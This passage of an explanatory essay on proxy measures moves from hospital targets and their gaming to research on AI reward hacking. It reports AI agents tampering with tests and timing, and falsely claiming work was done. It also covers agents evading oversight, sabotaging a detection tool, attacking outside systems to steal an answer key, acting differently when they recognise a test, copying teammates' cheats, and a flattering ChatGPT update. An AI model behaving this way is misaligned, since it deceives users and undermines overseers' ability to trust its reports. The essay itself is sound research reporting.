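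The lower target also caused harms that a blood pressure reading doesn't show. In the group with the lower target, 4.1% had sudden kidney damage serious enough to count as a major adverse event, compared with 2.5% in the other group, and fainting was more common too. The researchers thought much of the effect on the kidneys might be reversible. For most of these patients the benefits of the lower target outweighed the harms, but the researchers could know this only because they also counted deaths and kidney failures.

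ACCORD's researchers had tested the same two blood pressure targets on 4,733 people with diabetes and did not find a significant benefit. They estimated a 12% reduction in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, but their data were also consistent with a reduction as large as SPRINT's, so the two trials may not disagree. *Long‐term mortality in the SPRINT cohort* (Jaeger, Gaussoin and colleagues, 2025) uses about four more years of data to show that after SPRINT ended, the patients' blood pressure went back up and the survival benefit shrank, as would be expected if lower blood pressure was itself protecting them.

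### England's four-hour target

A hospital can respond to a target in many more ways than a patient's body can respond to a pill. In the early 2000s the British government published annual star ratings for every public health care organization in England. The ratings were based largely on a few key targets, and managers who missed them could lose their jobs. One target was for emergency departments to treat patients and admit them, transfer them or send them home within four hours.

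The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares the official figures with an independent survey of patients. In 2004–05, 96% of patients were within the limit according to official figures, but only 77% of those surveyed said their visit had been that short, up from 69% two years earlier. Waits probably did get shorter, but by less than the official figures suggested.

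Bevan and Hood also collected examples of gaming. Hospitals brought in extra staff and canceled operations while the government was measuring waits. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which tied up ambulances that other people needed. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for anyone they admitted as an emergency, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening cases within eight minutes, and there was evidence that staff in a third of the services had altered the recorded times.

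The clearest harm came from a target that limited how long new patients waited at eye clinics. One large hospital met it by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments. The target didn't cover these, so they were the unrewarded task in the incentive model. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years because of the cancellations and delays.

Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody could tell how far gaming had offset the improvements in waiting times, because the government had never audited the figures systematically. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied patient survival using 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments from April 2011 to March 2013. By then hospitals had to meet the waiting limit for 95% of patients. If they fell short in a given week, they could be fined about $300 for each late patient, roughly twice what they earned from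 an average visit.

Every hospital had the same four-hour target, and there were no good records from before it began, so the economists had no group of patients unaffected by the target to compare with. Instead, they used a graph of how long patients stayed, which has a huge spike just before four hours that is clearly due to the target. They drew a smooth curve through the rest of the graph to estimate how long patients would have stayed without the target. They concluded that the target had shortened stays by 21 minutes on average for the patients it affected, and by 59 minutes for those whom staff hurried out before four hours.

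To estimate the effect on deaths, the researchers treated patients who left just before the limit as a mixture of those who would have left then anyway and those who would have stayed longer. They used similar smooth curves for death rates to work out how many people in such a mixture would be expected to die within 30 days. The actual death rate was about 0.4 percentage points lower, a fall of 14%. After a year the fall was only about 3%, mainly because many more patients had died of other things by then. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, estimates that the target led to around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

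The deadline also distorted care. Hospitals admitted about 12% more of the affected patients, and since these patients received no significant extra treatment on the wards, hospitals seem to have admitted many of them just to meet the deadline. But the extra admissions don't appear to explain the lives saved. Deaths fell most for the diagnoses where waits fell most, such as sepsis and stroke, and didn't fall for several cancers, where an hour makes little difference. Deaths also fell by about the same amount when full wards kept hospitals from admitting so many extra patients.

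The estimate depends on the assumption that staff didn't choose which patients to hurry based on how likely they were to die. Gruber and colleagues tested this with facts about patients that the deadline couldn't have changed. The hurried patients were about as old, and about as likely to have come by ambulance, as expected. They had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate. The economists also found signs of false recording in less than 1% of cases. They reported the same 14% fall in the final version, published in 2023.

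The estimate has two gaps that matter for the dispute over gaming. The clock started when a patient entered the department, so time spent in an ambulance outside didn't count. The estimate also covered only emergency patients, so it would miss anyone whose operation a hospital canceled to free up staff. Still, these uncounted harms would have to be large to offset 15,000 prevented deaths, and most of Bevan and Hood's examples date from the target's first years. I think the four-hour target probably helped, though I'm more confident about emergency patients than about everyone else.

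### The American readmissions penalty

In 2012 the United States began to cut Medicare payments to hospitals with unusually many patients readmitted within 30 days of going home. This made sense because a patient with heart failure who has to return within weeks may have gone home too early or without proper follow-up. But a hospital can also lower its readmission rate by treating returning patients without admitting them, even when they need a bed, and a patient who dies at home doesn't count as a readmission.

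Rishi Wadhera and colleagues (2018) studied about eight million Medicare hospital stays and found that deaths in the 30 days after discharge rose faster for heart failure and pneumonia after the government announced the program, but not for heart attacks. Most of the additional deaths were among people who hadn't been readmitted. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) studied the same three conditions in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* and found no evidence that the announcement or the start of the penalties had raised deaths.

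The two teams disagree because each has to estimate how many patients would have died without the program. Deaths after a hospital stay for heart failure were rising before it began, so the estimate depends on how researchers extend that trend. If hospitals had also started treating milder cases without admitting them, the admitted patients would have been sicker on average, and a larger share would have died even without the penalties.

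*Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* reports that deaths among white patients with heart failure exceeded the projection by 0.67 percentage points (range 0.35 to 0.98), compared with a death rate of about 8.6% before the program. Among Black patients the excess was 0.30 points, which could be chance, and for pneumonia neither group showed a clear change. Within the same hospitals, readmissions for heart failure fell by 1.55 points more among Black patients than among white patients. If avoiding readmissions was killing people, deaths should also have risen more among Black patients, but there is no sign that they did. The estimates are too rough to rule that out, but they make the simplest version of the accusation less likely.

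The program may have had little effect, good or bad. *Unplanned 30-day readmissions, comorbidity and impact on one-year mortality*, an Australian study of heart failure, notes that readmissions fell less than people had hoped and that the debate over harm is still open. That debate will probably continue, because the government introduced the penalties nationwide without a randomized comparison.

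### Why some targets helped

These cases are famous, and people tend to remember dramatic results, so we can't use them to estimate how often medical targets do harm. But they make it less plausible that targets do harm simply because people push hard to meet them. SPRINT's doctors lowered blood pressure by about 15 points and English managers feared for their jobs, yet deaths fell in both cases. Gaming was also common in England's emergency departments, so it doesn't always cancel the benefit.

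How people changed the number seems to matter more. SPRINT's protocol encouraged doctors to use the kinds of drugs with the best evidence of preventing heart disease, whereas the drugs in CAST had been shown only to suppress extra beats. In emergency departments, a common way to meet the deadline was to deal with patients sooner, which is good for someone with sepsis, but at the eye clinic a convenient way was to cancel follow-up appointments. The two targets might have looked similar to a manager on paper, since both were limits on waiting that the same government imposed in the same years.

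This explanation doesn't fit ACCORD as well. Its doctors also used established treatments, and the patients' long history of diabetes may have mattered more. With so few cases, it is easy to find a pattern after the fact.

SPRINT and CAST suggest that the clinic should check how its AI system lowers blood pressure, since the system can choose patients' medication. If it uses the kinds of drugs SPRINT used, in similar patients and with regular kidney checks, the clinic has good reason to expect fewer deaths. If it finds some new way to lower the reading, the clinic won't know whether that prevents deaths, just as doctors before CAST knew that their drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but not whether they saved lives.

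## How far do AI systems drift from the goal when trained on a score?

Developers who train a language model on a reward model's scores can rarely check those scores against a measure as reliable as the count of deaths in a medical trial, because paying people to judge answers is expensive and detecting small differences takes many judgments. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a second reward model to represent the true goal.

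### A gold model in place of people

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which OpenAI had trained on people's choices between answers. The paper calls this the gold model and treats its scores as the truth. The gold model picked the better of two answers 100,000 times, and the researchers used 90,000 of those picks to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then pushed a language model's answers toward a high score from one proxy at a time, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

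The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first, then leveled off and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and R the gain in the gold score. The curves closely followed two formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The researchers fitted α and β to the data. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how soon it starts to fall. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n.

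| Drafts | KL distance (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The best number of drafts here is about 150. Choosing from 60,000 is worse than choosing from 10, but still much better than taking the first draft. The gain wouldn't disappear until about 24 million drafts. Whatever α and β are, the best-of-n formula returns the gold score to its starting value at four times the KL distance of the peak. The reinforcement learning formula does so at about 7.4 times the KL distance of its own peak.

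Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and only then ran the experiment with 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than one fitted to all the results afterwards. For reinforcement learning, they tried several formulas before choosing one, and they acknowledge that it probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

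Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and declined later. More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't change the gold score, whereas training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

When the researchers replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold was almost the same. One might have expected the more capable model to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. The larger model gained less because its answers were better to begin with. The researchers compared only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger systems.

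The researchers attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the extremal kind of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. In other experiments of this kind, they had seen models produce very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

The gold model is itself a proxy, so the experiment can't detect errors that it shares with the smaller models. If they all overrate answers that sound confident, optimization would produce nonsense that sounds more and more confident, and the experiment would measure no gap. Gao and colleagues say that their setup leaves out the difference between people's ratings and what people want. They also think their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and warn that the formulas might not hold for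 models that could.

### The curve in newer methods

Many developers now train the language model directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, using how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a simple quadratic in KL distance. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the shape. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), calls the pattern remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

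Training a proxy on more comparisons raises the peak gold score, but each further gain takes many more comparisons than the last. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, it tested up to 8,192 drafts to find the number that gave the highest gold score. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under that formula, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 adds about four-fifths as much as going from 600 to 6,000, but takes fifty times as many additional comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, and under it the two steps would add the same amount.

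Some developers now use a judge that writes out its assessment before giving a score. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), gold scores were higher with a larger judge and with a larger language model. The study covers only 16 combinations and doesn't claim to have found a general law. It also used the same gold evaluator to select the best stage of each training run and to score that stage, so the optimizer's curse probably makes the winning scores a little too high.

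### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

In April 2025, real users, rather than a gold model, revealed how a model had drifted. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

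OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more flattering. The company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new score used more information than the old one but produced a worse model. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes as a whole weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

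It is hard to know how much of this the ratings caused. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes that had each looked good alone might have caused the problem in combination. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

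Before releasing the model, OpenAI ran automated tests. The results looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured flattery. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so it could err in the same way as the reward it was meant to check.

Some of the expert testers who had talked to the model warned that it felt slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and style and didn't name flattery as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers than to the testers' impressions.

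Afterward, the company promised to test for flattery before each release and to try some models on volunteers first. It also committed to blocking a release over a model's behavior even when the trial results look good, based on testers' impressions if necessary. This last change goes furthest because it lets human judgment overrule a score. It depends on testers noticing the problem and on managers listening to a vague complaint when the figures are good.

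### Coding agents that pass the tests

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools and work through many steps. Developers train coding agents partly by rewarding code that passes tests. Flattery can't affect test results as it can thumbs-up ratings, but tests check only some of what the user wants, so an agent can sometimes pass them without solving the problem. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend.

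In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted how often reward hacking occurred. OpenAI's o3 did it in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. A model's rate of reward hacking therefore means little without a description of the tasks.

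In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program faster but tampered with the timing instead. METR asked it ten times whether the user had intended this, and all ten answers were no. The model could evidently distinguish the score from the goal, so a clearer explanation of the goal might not have changed much.

Models look for ways to cheat even when none exist. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models unseen programming problems in an environment where the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model searched for the answers, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned to do this in training environments where answers did leak. The pattern fits that explanation, but confirming it would require an experiment that varies the training environments.

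### From cheating on tests to other misbehavior

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues) reported that a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can also start to behave badly in other situations. The researchers gave a model documents that described ways of cheating, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to such cheating. At about the point where the model learned to cheat, its behavior also got worse in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of runs.

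Ordinary safety training, which consists mostly of chat conversations, made the model behave well in chats but left much of the misbehavior in agent tasks. It worked better to change the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated as much as before, but its other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think a model learns from human text that people who cheat also do other bad things, and that permission to cheat breaks this association. This suggests that much of the harm came from what cheating implied in context. It also means that two models with the same rate of reward hacking could behave very differently in other ways.

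Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, ran a larger version of the experiment at Anthropic. They trained a model the size of the company's Opus models on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew could be hacked. In simulated security exercises, the trained model attacked the systems of outside companies to steal an answer key, even after it had described those systems as real. Before this training, the model never made such an attack. The trained model also gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader.

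But the model appeared well behaved in tests with no obvious grader and no high reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no attempts by the model to sabotage research, unlike in the 2025 study, or to preserve itself. It seems to have misbehaved to raise its score on the task at hand. This makes the misbehavior harder to detect, because the model would have done well on a safety test without a visible grader. The researchers tentatively suggest that reward hacking in training contributed to recent incidents in which AI agents made unauthorized attacks on computer systems. The simulations make this plausible, but they don't show what happened in the training of the models involved.

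Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI devised a direct test of whether a model follows the grader or the people in charge, according to *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders value honesty while the grader rewards finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to edit a certain file, though its task required editing that file.

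A model that followed the leaders' wishes would keep its promise more often in the first case. A version of o3 from late in its training did the opposite, breaking the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. In normal training, following the developers' wishes and seeking the grader's reward produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so nobody could have told from the score which motive the model had.

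### How often current models do it

Developers have worked hard to reduce reward hacking, and the best recent rates are far lower than o3's. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tested agents in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

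OpenAI reported a similar result after running GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. In the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI acknowledges that such results have limits because models can sometimes tell that they are being evaluated.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of tasks designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. On one of the tasks where Fable 5.2 cheated, adding a line that said the environment was a benchmark of agent behavior cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went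 from 57% to 53%.

So a low score on a test of cheating can mean that a model seldom cheats, or that it seldom cheats when it recognizes a test. peralice stresses that the findings are tentative and come from a couple of days' work. But the problem they describe is familiar, because a rate of reward hacking is itself a score, and developers now train, choose and advertise models partly by how low it is.

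Records of real work avoid some of this difficulty, since nobody set up the tasks as a test. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents. In about 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, for instance by declaring a set of tests converted after deleting one that it had failed to convert. Agents also seriously evaded oversight in about 2% of sessions. At a rate of 2%, somebody who uses an agent for ten sessions a week would get a seriously false report about every five weeks.

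Milder cases are much more common. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of runs the agent didn't open all the files, and in about four-fifths of those, or more than half of all runs, it didn't tell the user.

### When one agent's cheat becomes an example

These studies mostly test one agent at a time, but agents increasingly work in teams and build on one another's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests what happens when agents can see each other's accepted work. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks for passing the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete, so an honest agent had to either fail the test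 or report the task.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of members' work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of the difference to a single sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The sentence only described how the system would score the agents, and left the rule against cheating in place. Cheating occurred in 30 of 68 lone agents who received the sentence and 4 of 68 team members who didn't.

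When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record (34%) still cheated, perhaps because even a rejected cheat showed them a way to pass a test that no honest solution could pass.

After an honest agent had posted a warning, 82% of agents copied a cheat that the record labeled accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat was unlabeled. This gives a team a reason to check work properly before accepting it, because a warning is less likely to stop agents from copying work once the system has approved it.

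These effects depend heavily on the model and the task. About four-fifths of the 20,111 agents were sessions of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for that model, and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on one problem, but on a second all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

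A software engineer's informal check mostly agrees with Vaid's study. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved shortcut in a body of code and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied the shortcut, but never removed it either, and Vaid's Claude runs had the same result. These results don't show that Claude models in general are immune. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

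### Christiano's forecast

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano forecast that machine learning would make people much better at getting what they can measure, and that other goals would fall behind. For example, he contrasted persuading someone with helping them find out what is true, and reducing reported crime with preventing crime. A system can learn to achieve the first goal in each pair by trial and error, because the result can soon be measured. Achieving the second requires understanding both what people want and consequences that may take years to appear.

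He expected the trouble to build slowly. Companies and governments would use AI to improve their measured results, and for a while life would seem to improve. They would patch the worst failures with new measures, which AI systems would learn to satisfy as well. Eventually, people would no longer be able to understand what was happening or change course.

The claim about which goals AI would achieve first has held up fairly well. AI has made great progress in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and in programming, where it can run the tests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

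However, they are skeptical of dramatic forecasts in general. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will come more slowly, largely at the pace at which people and organizations change. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient. If they are right, institutions have more time to notice a bad measure than Christiano feared. But an institution that adopts measures slowly may also be slow to drop a bad one. At the English eye clinic, which involved no AI, patients lost their sight over two years because of cancellations and delays.

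Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its staff's own jobs in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's Capabilities Index.

No model fully met the standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Few benchmarks score these weaknesses, though a good supervisor would notice them. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad sign for developers who use models as judges.

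This comparison is suggestive but weak evidence for Christiano's forecast, because the tasks all came from one organization and Fable may simply suit that organization's kind of work better. The comparison shows that the index misses something important about the two models. It doesn't show that open-ended ability has stopped improving, and an average of 82% against an employee's standard suggests that it hasn't. Tracking progress on the goals that Christiano worried about would require someone to keep grading such work by hand, because an automatic score would turn them into easily measured goals.

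The evidence that people are losing the ability to notice these failures is more mixed. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT within days, but flattery is easy to spot, and millions of people were seeing it. Subtler failures are easier to miss. When a grader marked some of Fable 5.2's work as cheating, peralice at first assumed that the grader was faulty, because the model's account of its solution sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the account didn't match those in the code. In the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, agents that claimed more than they had done missed planted defects almost twice as often as agents that had opened every file. A user who read only the final report could not have seen this difference.

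## Can a better score, or several scores, close the gap?

A clinic that finds a gap between its score and its patients' health will usually try to fix the score. The most ambitious fix would be a score that no system could raise while making patients' health worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which such a score exists.

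### Scores that nobody can hack

Their definition compares policies. A policy is a complete rule for how a system behaves, including any choices it makes at random. Let J_true be a policy's average true reward and J_proxy its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

If a policy π has a higher score but a lower true reward than another policy π′, a system that switches from π′ to π improves its score while making the real outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the score can never lower the true reward.

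A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values all three equally. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A score that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because each extra point means one more clean room and the robot can neglect only the kitchen in exchange. As a rule of thumb, a designer can leave details out if together they matter no more than any single thing the score counts.

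This works only while the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. If it can also act at random, the score becomes hackable. A robot that cleans the attic with a 60% chance and does nothing else scores 0.6. One that cleans the attic with a 50% chance and always cleans the kitchen scores only 0.5, although it gives the owner 1.5 clean rooms on average instead of 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any proxy score can rise while the true reward falls. If a system can use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same reward. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward is like a flat slope over the possible frequencies. Unless two slopes climb in exactly the same direction, some small step goes up one and down the other.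 This remains true even among policies that already do well on the proxy.

With a finite list of policies, there is always at least one unhackable pair besides the trivial ones. But language models generate words partly at random, and training adjusts the probabilities continuously, so this exception offers little protection for them. Unhackable scores also needn't be very useful; the robot's safe score, for example, doesn't reward it for cleaning the kitchen.

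The definition is deliberately strict. A proxy fails it if there is a single bad pair of policies, even if no realistic training run would move from one to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser standard. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the clinic's present care, and calls a proxy hackable if fully optimizing it gives a worse true result than that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a proxy repaired with feedback meets this standard. The looser standard is more sensible for a clinic, which wants its patients to end up better off than they are now and can tolerate some imperfect steps on the way.

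### Adding what the score left out

The obvious way to improve the knee patient's score is to add pain, mood and independence, and even rough measures of these can help a lot. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's rating, science, art and physical education don't count at all, so even a crude measure of those subjects removes some of the pressure to drop them. In the earlier example with fitness and comfort, a clinic that counted both could get their relative weight wrong by a factor of almost four and still do some good.

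More measures don't help if they all have the same weakness. Manheim notes that testing pupils in more subjects doesn't address cheating and takes up more lesson time. Some information is also hard to include in any measure. *The Limits of Data*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that large institutions need categories that many people can apply in the same way, which systematically excludes some kinds of knowledge. The clinic can ask every patient to rate her pain from 0 to 10, but it would struggle to record in a standard form that a woman can bear the pain yet has stopped picking up her granddaughter.

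### A sum, a product or the lowest rating

Once the clinic has several ratings, it has to decide how to combine them. Suppose patient A is rated 9 for fitness and 2 for comfort, while patient B is rated 4 for both. The table also shows A's scores if her comfort rating falls to 1.

| Rule | A (9 and 2) | A (9 and 1) | B (4 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| Product | 18 | 9 | 16 |
| Minimum | 2 | 1 | 4 |

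The sum puts A ahead in both cases, because her fitness makes up for any amount of discomfort. The minimum always puts B ahead. The product puts A ahead until her comfort falls to 1. The sum suits a clinic that thinks a gain in one rating can make up for any loss in another, and the minimum suits one that thinks it never can. But the minimum rises only when the lowest rating improves, so making A even fitter would not raise her score.

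The rankings also depend on details of the scales that perhaps nobody thought about. If the clinic records comfort from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, A has 9 and 20, and B has 4 and 40. Both the sum and the minimum reverse their rankings: B now has the higher sum, 44 to 29, and A has the higher minimum, 9 to 4. The product still favors A, because multiplying everyone's comfort by ten multiplies every product by ten. But the product depends on where the scale starts. If the clinic keeps the original scale and subtracts one point from everybody's comfort, A's product is 9 × 1 = 9 and B's is 4 × 3 = 12.

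None of these rules protects something the clinic doesn't rate, such as sleep.

### Several reward models at once

AI developers use similar rules to combine reward models. They train several on human choices, each from a different random starting point, and score answers with the group, called an ensemble. They hope that if one model overrates an answer, the others won't. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a setup like that of Gao's team, with a gold model in place of people. They scored each answer by the lowest rating in the ensemble, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, both methods almost eliminated the late fall in the gold score, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, both methods reduced the fall, and adding a small KL penalty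 prevented it.

Later in 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the models in an ensemble sometimes made the same mistake. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately, not just trained separately on human choices, presumably because their mistakes had less in common.

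The earlier example of 100 draft plans shows how shared errors limit the benefit of averaging several predictors. With one predictor, whose errors vary as much as the plans' true benefits, the winning plan had an average benefit of 1.77. Averaging five predictors with unrelated errors raises this to 2.29. If the errors of any two predictors have a correlation of 0.5, five predictors give only 1.98, and a thousand give 2.05. Perfect information would give 2.51. Averaging reduces only the errors that the predictors don't share, so it can't correct a bias towards confident answers that five models all learned from their raters. Neth observes that even a set of proxies can miss things that nobody can measure.

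### Keeping the scores separate

A clinic can also report its ratings side by side without combining them. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, recommend this for judging AI systems, because a single score hides cases where a system gets better in one way and worse in another. In their example, hiring software needs separate measures of whether it identifies suitable candidates, selects different groups at equal rates, and works on applicants from new settings.

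An overall average can even rank the worse clinic higher. Suppose clinic A's healthier patients average 80 and its sicker ones 50, while clinic B's average 78 and 48. Clinic A does better for both groups. But if 80% of A's patients are in the sicker group and only 20% of B's are, the overall averages are 56 for A and 72 for B. Manheim cites rankings of American states' schools that went wrong this way.

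How well a system performs also depends on which tasks the buyer gives it. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* models organizations that choose an AI system by its benchmark score, and finds that they do worse than the score suggests when the tasks they use most are the ones the system handles worst. For example, a system that gets 95% of letters right but only 60% of medication checks would score 91.5% on a benchmark with nine letters for every check. In a clinic where four tasks in five are medication checks and the rest are letters, it would get 67% right.

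Separate scores let a buyer see this, but a manager who has to pick one system must still weigh them against each other, and a training method that needs a reward must still combine them. If nobody discusses the weights, they may depend on the order in which the scores were presented.

### Written criteria as a reward

Another possible repair is to train models on long lists of criteria like HealthBench's, as well as test with them. Anisha Gunjal and colleagues did this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). For each medical or scientific question, one language model wrote a list of criteria and a second judged answers against it. At best, the resulting system scored over a quarter higher on HealthBench questions than one trained on a judge's general impression. But HealthBench grades answers in much the same way, so some of the improvement may come from learning to satisfy that kind of judge.

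Criteria make it easier to see why an answer got its score, and a developer can correct a criterion without retraining a reward model. But the model being scored can learn what the lists of criteria usually contain. In the earlier knee example, a stock paragraph that advised rest and a doctor's visit and asked about swelling would get 12 of the 15 points, whether or not the model had understood the patient's problem.

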